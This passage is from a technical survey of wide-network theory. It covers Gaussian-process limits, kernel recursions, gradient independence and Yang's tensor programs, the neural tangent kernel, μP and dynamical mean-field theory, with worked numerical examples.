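The theorems for deep networks under 1/n scaling show where training ends if it converges, but not that it converges or how long it takes. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that a single density of neurons is enough only for two-layer networks, and that the extensions to deeper networks rest on different assumptions and reach different conclusions. According to the paper, it is still an open question whether parts of the approach carry over to other architectures.

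*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence and gives a rate, but outside $1/n$ scaling. It shows that the expected squared loss of a deep network of finite width falls exponentially towards a small floor when training runs in continuous time with Gaussian noise and a penalty on large weights. The required width is of order $\tau P/\lambda_1$, up to logarithms and a factor for the scale of the output. Here $P$ is the number of training examples, $\lambda_1$ measures how distinguishable their inputs are, and $\tau$ is the inverse noise temperature, which must be at least of order $P/\lambda_1$. For 1,000 examples, $\lambda_1=1$ and the smallest allowed $\tau$, that is about a million neurons per layer, before constants and logarithms.

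Most earlier proofs of this type required the weights to stay close to their starting values, which rules out feature learning. Tsipory and colleagues do not need this restriction. In their experiments, the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights changed during training, a sign that the networks left the regime covered by those earlier proofs. But their hidden weights start with mean zero and the standard $1/\sqrt n$ scaling, so the neurons' inputs stay random and the middle layers do not start out collapsed. The proof therefore does not settle convergence for deep networks with averaged inputs.

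## Networks with zero-mean random weights: random inputs, predictable layer statistics

Starting weights with mean zero, the usual choice in practice, call for standard scaling, because under $1/n$ scaling the signals vanish as the network widens. Let all hidden layers have width $n$, and let all weights be independent with mean 0 and variance $c$. For an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates, the network before training computes

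$$h_{1,i}=\frac1{\sqrt d}\sum_{k=1}^d w_{1,ik}\,x_k,\qquad h_{\ell,j}=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_{\ell,ji}\,\sigma(h_{\ell-1,i}),\qquad f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n\beta_j\,\sigma(h_{L-1,j}),$$

where $L$ counts layers of weights. Biases would only add a constant to the variance of each pre-activation, so we leave them out.

As in the single layer of ReLU neurons at the start, each pre-activation is random, but averages over a wide layer are nearly deterministic. In a deep network, these averages determine the distribution of the next layer's pre-activations.

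### Gaussian inputs

In the simplest case, a two-layer network, the output is a sum of $n$ independent mean-zero terms $\beta_i\,\sigma(h_{1,i})$ divided by $\sqrt n$, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as $n$ grows. The outputs for any fixed list of inputs form a vector that is likewise a scaled sum of $n$ independent random vectors, so they become jointly Gaussian. In this limit the network is therefore a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite list of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its mean and its covariance between pairs of inputs describe it completely.

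Neal (1994) described this limit in a technical report, republished as the book chapter *Priors for Infinite Networks* (1996). He wanted to know which functions a Bayesian statistician favours by placing a prior distribution on a network's weights. Typical functions can be smooth or as jagged as Brownian motion, depending on the nonlinear function and the first-layer weights.

In a deeper network, the input to each second-layer neuron behaves like such an output. Two second-layer neurons receive the same first-layer activations through independent zero-mean weights, so their inputs have zero covariance. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the neurons differ, whereas under $1/n$ scaling the layer collapses.

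### The kernel recursion

Once we fix the activations of layer $\ell-1$, Gaussian weights make the pre-activations of layer $\ell$ exactly Gaussian at any width, as in the single-layer example. They are independent across neurons, with covariance $c\,q_{\ell-1}(x,x')$ between two inputs, where

$$q_\ell(x,x')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma(h_{\ell,i}(x))\,\sigma(h_{\ell,i}(x'))$$

is the kernel of layer $\ell$. Layer $\ell$ thus depends on everything before it only through the kernel of layer $\ell-1$.

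The kernel is an average over neurons, so it converges to a fixed number $C_\ell(x,x')$. Let $K_\ell=c\,C_{\ell-1}$ be the limiting covariance of the pre-activations in layer $\ell$, starting from $C_0=\langle x,x'\rangle/d$. Then

$$C_\ell(x,x')=\mathbb E\big[\sigma(u)\,\sigma(v)\big],\qquad (u,v)\sim N\!\left(0,\begin{pmatrix}K_\ell(x,x)&K_\ell(x,x')\\K_\ell(x,x')&K_\ell(x',x')\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

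The recursion needs only three numbers per pair of inputs and never mentions $n$. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, derived it for deep networks and showed how to compute it numerically for any well-behaved nonlinear function. For ReLU, Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul had already published a closed form in 2009. If $u$ and $v$ have variance 1 and correlation $\cos\theta$, then

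$$\mathbb E\big[\sigma(u)\,\sigma(v)\big]=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{2\pi}.$$

For example, take weights with variance $c=2$ and two perpendicular inputs with $|x|^2=d/2$, so that the first-layer pre-activations have variance 1 and correlation 0. The formula gives $C_1(x,x')=1/(2\pi)=0.159$ for the pair, where $\theta=\pi/2$, and $C_1(x,x)=\tfrac12$ for a single input, where $\theta=0$. Multiplying both by $c=2$ gives second-layer pre-activations with variance 1 and correlation 0.318. Two further steps raise the correlation to 0.494 and then 0.605. The variance stays at 1 because the ReLU's variance recursion is linear, as Lesser and Chowdhury point out, and $c=2$ gives it a slope of one.

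A finite network comes close to these numbers. For the two perpendicular inputs, the product of two first-layer activations has a standard deviation of 0.474. At width 10,000 the correlation in the second layer is therefore $0.318\pm0.009$. Each second-layer pre-activation still varies by $\pm1$ between random draws.

### Why the recursion is not yet a proof

The step from one layer to the next assumed that the earlier layer is already Gaussian with independent neurons. At finite width, this is only approximately true beyond the first layer, and the error could distort the limit of the next layer. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem in their main derivation by sending the widths to infinity one layer at a time, so that each layer reaches its limit before the next one uses it.

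Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved the result for hidden layers that grow together, each at its own rate. They assume Gaussian weights and a nonlinear function that satisfies $|\sigma(u)|\le a+m|u|$ for some constants $a$ and $m$. ReLU and the sigmoid function satisfy this bound, but an exponential function does not. Some condition of this kind is necessary. Matthews and colleagues construct a function that turns a Gaussian variable into a Cauchy variable, which has no mean, so the average activation does not converge to a fixed value as the layer widens.

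For Gaussian weights, a short variance calculation shows that the kernel still concentrates when all the layer widths grow together. Given the previous layer's kernel, $q_\ell$ is an average of $n$ independent terms, so its variance is of order $1/n$. Fluctuations in the previous kernel add a second contribution, also of order $1/n$ by the same argument one layer earlier. In the ReLU example, each hidden layer adds about $5/n$ to the relative variance of $q_\ell(x,x)$, so after three hidden layers of width 10,000 the relative standard deviation is about 4%. At large width, the total variance stays small for any fixed number of layers, but not if the number of layers grows in proportion to the width.

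The limiting Gaussian process gives Bayesian predictions in closed form. For a vector $t$ of training targets and noise variance $s^2$, the predicted mean at a new input is $k^\top(K+s^2I)^{-1}t$, where $K$ contains the output covariances between training inputs and $k$ those between the new input and the training inputs. Lee and colleagues found that the accuracy of networks trained by gradient methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 approached that of the Gaussian process as the networks widened. Matthews and colleagues sampled finite Bayesian networks on six small datasets and found close agreement with the Gaussian process on five.

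### The backward pass and gradient independence

Under standard scaling, we multiply the derivative of the output by $\sqrt n$ to get backward signals of order one, $b_{\ell,i}=\sqrt n\,\partial f/\partial h_{\ell,i}$. The chain rule gives

$$b_{L-1,j}=\beta_j\,\sigma'(h_{L-1,j}),\qquad b_{\ell,i}=\sigma'(h_{\ell,i})\,\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n w_{\ell+1,ji}\,b_{\ell+1,j}.$$

If the weights in the second formula were independent of the signals $b_{\ell+1,j}$, the sum would be another Gaussian variable. Its variance would be $c$ times the mean squared backward signal of layer $\ell+1$. The kernel of the backward signals, $\frac1n\sum_i b_{\ell,i}(x)\,b_{\ell,i}(x')$, would then converge to a number $D_\ell(x,x')$ with

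$$D_\ell(x,x')=c\,D_{\ell+1}(x,x')\;\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(u)\,\sigma'(v)\big],\qquad D_L=1,$$

where $(u,v)$ has the same distribution as in the forward recursion. For ReLU the last factor is the probability that a neuron is active on both inputs, $(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi)$. For a single input it is $\tfrac12$, so weights of variance 2 preserve the size of the backward signals from layer to layer.

But the weights are not independent of the signals. The signal $b_{\ell+1,j}$ contains $\sigma'(h_{\ell+1,j})$, and $w_{\ell+1,ji}$ is one of the weights that produced $h_{\ell+1,j}$ in the forward pass. The gradient independence assumption is that the backward pass uses a fresh draw of the weights, independent of the forward pass. Theorists used it for years because the resulting formulas agreed with simulations.

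One common defence is that the two passes hardly overlap. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) observes that the forward sum into neuron $j$ and the backward sum into neuron $i$ have only the term with $w_{ji}$ in common. That does not settle the matter, because small overlaps can add up. The weight $w_{ji}$ shifts $h_{\ell+1,j}$ by $w_{ji}\,\sigma(h_{\ell,i})/\sqrt n$, and this shifts the signal $b_{\ell+1,j}$ in proportion to its derivative $g_j=\partial b_{\ell+1,j}/\partial h_{\ell+1,j}$. Inserting the shift into the backward sum gives an extra term

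$$\sigma(h_{\ell,i})\cdot\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n w_{\ell+1,ji}^2\,g_j\;\to\;c\,\sigma(h_{\ell,i})\,\mathbb E[g].$$

This has order one because each of the $n$ overlaps contributes $1/n$ with the same sign. Under $1/n$ scaling, the extra term vanishes.

Under standard scaling it vanishes only if $\mathbb E[g]=0$, which holds if the output weights are independent of everything else and distributed symmetrically around zero. Flipping the sign of all the output weights flips the sign of every backward signal, and so of every $g_j$, but leaves the forward pass up to the last hidden layer unchanged. The average of the $g_j$ is therefore also distributed symmetrically around zero, and since it converges to a fixed number, that number must be zero.

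### Yang's condition and counterexample

Yang (2020) proves a general version in *Tensor Programs II*. Calculations that assume gradient independence are correct if the output weights have mean zero, are independent of all other parameters and are not used elsewhere in the network. This condition constrains only the output weights, although the assumption is about the hidden weights. Hidden layers may even share one weight matrix, as they do across time steps in a recurrent network.

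Yang's counterexample replaces the random output weights with a plain average. It has two hidden layers. The input is zero and the first-layer biases are 1, so every first-layer activation equals 1. The second layer has the nonlinear function $\sigma(z)=z^2$, standard scaling and weights of variance 1. The output is $\frac1n\sum_j h_{2,j}^2$. Multiplied by $n$, its derivative with respect to the activation of first-layer neuron $i$ is

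$$\frac{2}{\sqrt n}\sum_j w_{2,ji}\,h_{2,j}=\frac2n\sum_j w_{2,ji}^2+\frac2n\sum_j\sum_{k\ne i}w_{2,ji}\,w_{2,jk}.$$

Under the gradient independence assumption, the backward signal would be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. The second sum on the right behaves that way, but the first converges to 2. The true backward signal therefore has mean 2 and variance 4. Its mean square is 8 instead of 4, and this error remains as the network gets wider.

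The gradient independence assumption also fails after the first training step, because updates are computed from the forward and backward signals and the weights then depend on both. *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) therefore uses the assumption only at the start of training. The assumption also fails when the number of layers grows in proportion to the width, because small dependences accumulate. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* shows that assuming independence in this case gives the wrong expected value for some products of forward and backward quantities.

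### One theorem for many architectures

Yang avoids repeating these arguments for each new architecture by describing a network's computation as a tensor program, which is a list of vectors with $n$ coordinates, one per neuron. The program computes each new vector from earlier ones, either by applying a function coordinate by coordinate or by multiplying a vector by a random Gaussian matrix or its transpose. The matrix entries have variance of order $1/n$. The forward pass uses the matrices, and the backward pass uses their transposes.

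Yang's master theorem concerns averages over coordinates. Take any $k$ vectors $h^1,\dots,h^k$ from the program, and any function $\psi$ that grows no faster than a polynomial. The functions within the program must also satisfy this growth condition. Then, with probability one,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\psi(h^1_i,\dots,h^k_i)\;\to\;\mathbb E\,\psi(Z^1,\dots,Z^k)\quad\text{as }n\to\infty.$$

The variables $Z^1,\dots,Z^k$ describe one typical neuron and may depend on one another, because the same neuron appears in all $k$ vectors. Different neurons behave like independent copies. If $\psi$ is the product of two activations, the theorem implies that the kernel converges. If $\psi$ is 1 when a neuron is active on both of two inputs and 0 otherwise, the theorem gives the fraction of neurons active on both inputs. For the perpendicular inputs of the ReLU example, this fraction is 0.25 in the first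 hidden layer and 0.302 in the second.

Simple rules determine the $Z$'s. Applying a function to a vector applies the same function to its $Z$. Multiplying a vector by a random matrix gives a new Gaussian $Z$, whose covariance with other products of the same matrix follows the kernel recursion. In *Tensor Programs II* these rules suffice because the theorem covers only programs that resemble backpropagation and satisfy a generalized form of the condition on the output weights.

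Yang's *Tensor Programs III* (2020) removes the restriction. If an earlier step multiplied by the transpose of the same matrix, the new $Z$ is the Gaussian variable plus a correction. The correction is a combination of the vectors that the transpose acted on, weighted by expected derivatives like $\mathbb E[g]$ above. The standard example is $A^\top A\,v$, where $A$ is an $n\times n$ matrix with independent entries of variance $1/n$ and $v$ is a vector of independent standard normal variables. The result is approximately $v+g$, where $g$ is a fresh Gaussian vector of the same size as $v$. Gradient independence would drop the $v$, which is the missing mean of 2 in the counterexample.

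### The neural tangent kernel

The forward and backward averages combine in a quantity that controls how a network starts to learn. Suppose that gradient descent takes one small step of size $\alpha$ on a training example $x'$. To first order, the output at another input $x$ changes by $-\alpha\,\mathcal L'\,\Theta(x,x')$, where $\mathcal L'$ is the derivative of the loss at $x'$ and

$$\Theta(x,x')=\sum_{\text{weights }w}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w}$$

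is the neural tangent kernel. Arthur Jacot and co-workers introduced it in 2018 and showed that it converges to a deterministic limit as the widths go to infinity one after another.

The sum runs over all weights, about $n^2$ per layer, but it factorizes. The derivative for a hidden weight $w_{\ell,ji}$ is $\frac1n\,b_{\ell,j}\,\sigma(h_{\ell-1,i})$. Multiplying the derivatives for two inputs and summing over $i$ and $j$ gives

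$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_j b_{\ell,j}(x)\,b_{\ell,j}(x')\Big)\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\sigma(h_{\ell-1,i}(x))\,\sigma(h_{\ell-1,i}(x'))\Big)\;\to\;D_\ell(x,x')\,C_{\ell-1}(x,x').$$

Each layer contributes the product of a backward average and a forward average, and $\Theta$ converges to the sum of these products over the layers. For a three-layer ReLU network with weights of variance 2 and the two perpendicular inputs from before, the contributions are:

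| Layer of weights $\ell$ | Forward kernel $C_{\ell-1}$ | Backward kernel $D_\ell$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.302 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.159 | 0.603 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.247 | 1 | 0.247 |

The total is 0.343, compared with 1.5 for two copies of the same input, where every layer contributes $\tfrac12\cdot1$. A training step on one input therefore changes the output at a perpendicular input by 23% as much as at the input itself, and this percentage is nearly the same for every random draw of a wide network.

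The sum has about $n^2$ terms per layer, but its relative fluctuations shrink only as $1/\sqrt n$ because all the terms in a layer are products of the same $2n$ pairs of signals. *Tensor Programs II* proves convergence for any architecture that can be written as a tensor program and meets the condition on the output weights. Yang also computed the limit explicitly for a recurrent network, a transformer and a network with batch normalization. Simulations at widths from 64 to 8,192, with 100 random seeds, agreed with these limits. An earlier version of the theory appeared in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019).

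### How fast the limits set in

The master theorem gives no rate of convergence. Two papers from 2026 supply rates for the forward pass.

Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, give a convergence rate for every tensor program that does not use transposes and whose functions change at a bounded rate. They use the Wasserstein distance, the average gap between two random quantities after the best possible pairing of their values. The distance between the vectors of a finite network, each divided by the square root of its width, and those of its Gaussian limit is at most a constant times the sum of $1/\sqrt m$ over all hidden widths $m$. The error of every kernel entry shrinks at the same rate. Earlier rates assumed fully connected networks, which use each matrix once per input, but this one also covers recurrent networks. The constant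 depends on the inputs and the length of the program, and the paper does not compute it.

*Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) drops the assumption of Gaussian weights and studies fully connected networks whose weights are i.i.d. from any distribution with enough finite moments. The theorem requires a finite 20th moment for one hidden layer, and each further layer doubles that order. At a single input, the output's distribution approaches a Gaussian at the rate $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the width. The same rate holds for a finite list of inputs under extra conditions. Because the constants in the bound are explicit, Celli can let the number of hidden layers grow with the width, but only about as fast as $(\log_2 n)^{1/3}$. The constants are also very large, with one factor above seven million for a single hidden layer, so the bound establishes the rate without indicating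 a practical width.

For fully connected networks with Gaussian weights, earlier papers had already proved that the output distribution approaches a Gaussian at the faster rate $1/n$. This is consistent with kernel fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt n$. Given the last hidden layer, the output is exactly Gaussian, with a variance that fluctuates around its limit by order $1/\sqrt n$. Across many random networks, the effects of variances above and below the limit cancel to first order, which leaves a distortion of order $1/n$ in the output distribution. In a two-layer ReLU network, the excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a Gaussian, is $15/n$, or 0.15 at width 100.

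Roberts and Yaida's textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) develops these finite-width corrections systematically. With Gaussian weights, the first layer is exactly Gaussian and has a deterministic tangent kernel. Non-Gaussian behaviour and fluctuations of the tangent kernel both begin in the second layer.

### Many inputs

All of these theorems fix the list of inputs before the width goes to infinity, an assumption that summaries of the theory often omit. Training sets can contain more examples than any layer has neurons. With $P$ inputs, the kernel of a layer is a $P\times P$ matrix, and if $P$ grows with the width, the matrix as a whole may not converge even when each entry does.

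Suppose, as an idealized case, that the activations have mean 0 and variance 1 and are independent across inputs. The limiting kernel is then the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 1. In a finite layer, each off-diagonal entry is off by about $1/\sqrt n$. The squared errors of all $P^2$ entries add up to about $P^2/n$, and this total equals the sum of the squared deviations of the $P$ eigenvalues from 1. A typical eigenvalue therefore deviates by about $\sqrt{P/n}$, which is $\sqrt P$ times the error in a single entry. The Marchenko–Pastur law for random matrices gives the full range of the eigenvalues, which for $P\le n$ spread from $(1-\sqrt{P/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{P/n})^2$.

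| Inputs $P$ at width $n=10{,}000$ | Typical error of an off-diagonal entry | Range of eigenvalues (limit: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.81 to 1.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0 to 4 |

Yang's example $A^\top A\,v\approx v+g$ is the last row in another form. Each entry of $A^\top A$ is close to the corresponding entry of the identity matrix, but multiplying by $v$ adds up $n$ small errors per coordinate, and the total error $g$ is as large as $v$ itself. With more inputs than neurons, the kernel also does not have full rank. For the 60,000 training images in MNIST, the kernel of a layer of width 10,000 has at least 50,000 zero eigenvalues.

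The spread affects predictions because the Gaussian-process formula contains the inverse of $K+s^2I$, and small eigenvalues dominate an inverse. Even if a network is wide enough for every kernel entry to be accurate to 1%, its predictions may still be far from those of its Gaussian process when the training set is large.

For Gaussian features, the kernel matrix $R$ still self-averages along any direction chosen in advance. $R$ follows a Wishart distribution, so if $V$ is its mean and $s$ is a vector in that direction, the ratio $s^\top R\,s/s^\top V s$ has mean 1 and variance $2/n$, regardless of $P$. This result does not apply to the extreme eigenvalues, because their eigenvectors depend on $R$ itself.

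In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) build a theory of this regime on that property. They study Bayesian networks, whose weights follow a random initial distribution conditioned on the training data, and let $P$ grow in proportion to $n$. Because the activations of a real network are not Gaussian, they approximate each layer's kernel as a Wishart matrix that fluctuates around the value set by the previous layer. The theory then describes the fluctuations of a $P\times P$ matrix with a single number per hidden layer.

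The theory was tested by sampling finite networks with up to about ten hidden layers and about a thousand training examples. For networks of width 200 with a smooth, S-shaped activation on MNIST, the predictions matched the sampled training loss and test error with $R^2$ values of 0.993 and 0.999. The infinite-width limit served as the comparison. Discrepancies appeared when the network was deep and the training set was also large.

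### The mean output of one given network

Self-averaging makes layer statistics nearly the same for almost all wide random networks, but a network's mean output over random inputs can differ between networks at every width. Suppose a ReLU network has $n$ input coordinates, one hidden layer of $n$ neurons, and weights of variance 2, with each layer's weighted sums divided by $\sqrt n$. If the input coordinates are independent standard normals, each hidden neuron's activation averages about 0.564 over inputs. The network's mean output is the sum of these averages, weighted by the random output weights and divided by $\sqrt n$. Across networks, it has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.80, however large $n$ is. Physicists call an average for one fixed set of weights quenched and an average over the weights as well annealed. Here the annealed average is zero and gives no information about a particular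 network's mean output.

The usual way to find the quenched average is to run many random inputs through the network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) compute it from the weights instead, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a fully connected network.) In the first hidden layer, each neuron's pre-activation is exactly Gaussian over inputs, and its variance is the sum of the neuron's squared weights. A formula then gives the neuron's mean activation. Multiplying these means by the next weight matrix gives the mean pre-activations of the next layer.

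From then on the distributions are only approximately Gaussian. The method therefore also tracks covariances and, for more accuracy, higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a Gaussian. The method works because the neurons of a wide random layer are nearly independent when the inputs are random. The covariance between two different neurons is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$, so corrections that involve powers of it shrink quickly as $n$ grows. The variances of single neurons do not shrink, and the algorithm treats them separately.

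For networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that when $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$, a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ can be reached in order $n/\varepsilon^2$ operations, compared with order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of width 256, their algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rare events, which random samples rarely include.

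## Averages during training when weights start at zero mean

Training makes the weights depend on the signals that have passed through them, so the recursions for random networks no longer apply unchanged. Averages over a wide layer can still converge. But a hidden neuron's input now contains both a random sum and an average, and the network's scaling determines whether the average is large enough to matter.

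### The input after one training step

We keep the earlier network, with hidden weights of mean 0 and variance $c$ and sums divided by $\sqrt n$, and train it for one step on an example $x'$. The step changes the weight $w_{\ell,ji}$ in proportion to $b_{\ell,j}(x')\,\sigma(h_{\ell-1,i}(x'))$. For any input $x$, the receiving neuron's new pre-activation is

$$h^{\rm new}_{\ell,j}(x)=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_i w_{\ell,ji}\,\sigma\big(h^{\rm new}_{\ell-1,i}(x)\big)\;-\;\eta\,b_{\ell,j}(x')\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\sigma\big(h_{\ell-1,i}(x')\big)\,\sigma\big(h^{\rm new}_{\ell-1,i}(x)\big).$$

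Here $w_{\ell,ji}$ are the starting weights, and $\eta$ contains the learning rate, the derivative of the loss and any remaining powers of $n$.

The sum over starting weights stays random at every width, as before training. The learned part contains the average of old activations times new ones over the previous layer. In a wide layer, this average is nearly the same for every random start. All neurons $j$ share it, so their learned shifts differ only through their own backward signals $b_{\ell,j}$.

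The size of the shift depends on $\eta$. The tangent-kernel parametrization divides the output by $\sqrt n$ and keeps the learning rate $\alpha$ the same at every width. Each hidden weight then moves by order $1/n$, and $\eta=\alpha\mathcal L'/\sqrt n$. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) introduced the maximal update parametrization, or μP, which in one of its equivalent forms divides the output by $n$ and multiplies the learning rate by $n$. Each hidden weight then moves by order $1/\sqrt n$, and $\eta=\alpha\mathcal L'$.

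For example, let the backward signal be 1, let $\alpha\mathcal L'=-1$, and let the average product of old and new activations be 0.5:

| Width $n$ | Shift of the pre-activation, tangent-kernel parametrization | Shift of the pre-activation, μP | Typical change of one hidden weight, μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

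Under μP, when a neuron's input is a sum of 10,000 terms and its starting weights are of order one, a change of 0.01 in each weight can contribute as much to the input as the starting weights do. The starting weights have random signs, so their terms mostly cancel, while the changes follow the pattern of the activations that multiply them, so their terms add up.

The tangent-kernel network learns even though its hidden neurons barely move. Each of its $n$ neurons shifts by order $1/\sqrt n$ in the direction that improves the output. The sum of these aligned shifts is divided by $\sqrt n$, so the output changes by order one. In the infinite-width limit, the activation kernels keep their initial values, so the tangent kernel stays fixed throughout training.

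### Why a network has to choose

Yang and Hu consider all parametrizations that scale the weights, their starting size and the learning rate with powers of the width. They call a parametrization stable if activations and outputs do not blow up as the network widens. For tanh and a smooth version of ReLU, they prove that if a stable parametrization's output changes during training, then either its features evolve in the infinite-width limit or its output follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel. In this family, μP is the only stable parametrization that updates every layer as much as stability allows.

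PyTorch's default settings belong to the fixed-kernel class, because the learning rate has to shrink like $1/n$ to keep the output bounded. A learning rate of order $1/\sqrt n$ would move the hidden neurons by order one, but the output would grow without bound as $n$ increases. At the start, the last-layer activations are independent of the output weights, so their weighted sum over $n$ neurons grows only like $\sqrt n$. The update aligns the activations with those weights, and the sum then grows like $n$. μP prevents this by dividing the output by an extra $\sqrt n$. Yang and Hu trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and found that the largest usable learning rate fell like $1/n$ with the default settings but stayed constant under μP.

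Ordinary networks with default settings do learn features. Tsipory and colleagues suggest that this is because they have finite width and train with larger steps than the infinite-width analysis allows.

For two-layer networks, μP is the same as mean-field scaling. In deeper networks they differ because μP keeps the large random initial weights in the middle layers, which prevents those layers from collapsing. μP also makes the output an average over the last hidden layer. With zero-mean output weights, this average starts near zero. As the width grows, its value after each training step approaches a deterministic limit.

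### Weights that serve in both passes

After the first step, the random part of a neuron's input is no longer a sum of independent terms, because the weights in that sum were also used in the backward pass that produced the update.

Consider a second-layer neuron $j$ in a three-layer network under μP. In the backward pass, first-layer neuron $i$ receives the sum $\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_k w_{2,ki}\,b_{2,k}$, which contains the term $w_{2,ji}\,b_{2,j}/\sqrt n$. The training step moves neuron $i$ in proportion to this sum, so its new activation contains a trace of $w_{2,ji}$. In the next forward pass, neuron $j$ multiplies that activation by $w_{2,ji}/\sqrt n$ again. The products contain the squares $w_{2,ji}^2$, which are all positive, so the $n$ traces add up to

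$$-\alpha\mathcal L'\,\frac{\langle x,x'\rangle}{d}\;c\;\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(h_1^{\rm new}(x))\,\sigma'(h_1(x'))\big]\;b_{2,j}(x').$$

This has order one, like the learned shift, and is a fixed number times the neuron's own backward signal. The corresponding term in the backward pass vanished before training. Under the tangent-kernel parametrization it also vanishes during training, because first-layer neurons move only by order $1/\sqrt n$.

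The correction can be as large as the effect it corrects. For ReLU neurons with $c=1$, a small step, and the same input $x=x'$ with $|x|^2=d$, the expectation in the formula and the average of old and new activations in the learned shift are both about $\tfrac12$. A theory that uses independent weights for the two passes would therefore leave out half of the neuron's movement along its backward signal.

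Yang and Hu prove a general version for any fixed number of training steps. The random part of each input is a Gaussian variable plus a weighted sum of the neuron's own earlier backward signals. In a linear network, the total is still Gaussian, but its variance differs from what independent weights would give. With nonlinear neurons, the total is generally not Gaussian, because the backward signals contain the factor $\sigma'$.

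### Dynamical mean-field theory and its response functions

The input at step $t$ depends on all earlier steps, so a single kernel per layer is no longer enough. In *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) describe the whole history with dynamical mean-field theory. This method from physics replaces a large random system with one typical element, here a neuron, whose surroundings must have the statistics that such elements produce.

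Their kernels compare activations, or backward signals, at two inputs and two training times:

$$C_\ell(x,t;x',s)=\frac1n\sum_i\sigma\big(h_{\ell,i}(x,t)\big)\,\sigma\big(h_{\ell,i}(x',s)\big),\qquad D_\ell(x,t;x',s)=\frac1n\sum_i b_{\ell,i}(x,t)\,b_{\ell,i}(x',s).$$

In infinitely small training steps and with $c=1$, a typical neuron in layer $\ell$ has the input

$$h(x,t)=u(x,t)+\sum_{x'}\int_0^t\Big[A_{\ell-1}(x,t;x',s)-\mathcal L'(x',s)\,C_{\ell-1}(x,t;x',s)\Big]\,b(x',s)\,ds,$$

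where the sum runs over the training examples. The term $u$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $C_{\ell-1}$. The term with $C_{\ell-1}$ in the brackets is the learned update, and $A_{\ell-1}$ accounts for the reuse of weights. $A_{\ell-1}$ is a response function, which measures how a small push at one time affects the system later:

$$A_{\ell-1}(x,t;x',s)=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial\,\sigma(h_{\ell-1}(x,t))}{\partial\,r_{\ell-1}(x',s)}\right].$$

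Here $r_{\ell-1}$ is the Gaussian part of the backward sum that a neuron in layer $\ell-1$ receives. Perturbing that sum changes the neuron's weights, and through them its later activation. In the one-step example, this derivative gives the same factor as the hand calculation. The backward signals follow an analogous equation with the kernel $D_{\ell+1}$ and a second response function, $B_\ell$.

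The kernels $C$ and $D$ and the response functions self-average, and so do the tangent kernel, the outputs and the loss, which follow from them. The histogram of neuron inputs over a layer also self-averages, although the input of each individual neuron remains random.

To solve the equations, Bordelon and Pehlevan guess the kernels, simulate many typical neurons, average over them to get new kernels, and repeat. With $P$ training examples and $T$ time points, the compute time grows as $P^3T^3$. Ten examples and 100 time points require a kernel of 1,000 by 1,000 entries in every layer. The method takes less compute than training a real network only if the width is much larger than $PT$. The derivation is not a proof, and it assumes that $P$ and $T$ stay fixed as the width grows. At the standard strength of feature learning, its result agrees with the limit that Yang and Hu derived rigorously.

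Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the theory on ten CIFAR-10 images, using tanh networks with three hidden layers. The predicted kernels matched those of finite networks almost perfectly from a width of about 500. Errors were larger in later layers for the activation kernels and in earlier layers for the backward kernels, because each pass accumulates randomness as it moves through the network.

They also tested setting the response functions to zero, which amounts to assuming gradient independence. In a linear network with five hidden layers of width 1,000 and 100 training examples, this approximation failed to follow the true loss once feature learning was strong, whereas the full theory followed it closely. The approximation works early in training or when features barely change.

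### Do networks of different widths learn the same function?

Ten images are far from a realistic task. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks of many widths under μP and compared their losses, outputs on individual test points, kernels and pre-activation distributions throughout training. The main experiments used online training, in which the network sees fresh data at each step. The widest network served as a stand-in for the infinite-width limit.

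| Task | Amount of training | Width at which the loss nearly stops depending on width |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M, small images, with residual networks | one pass through 5 million images | 128 channels |
| ImageNet, photographs, with residual networks | four passes with heavy random alteration of the images | about 512 channels |
| Wikitext-103, text, with transformers | one pass | about 4,000 |

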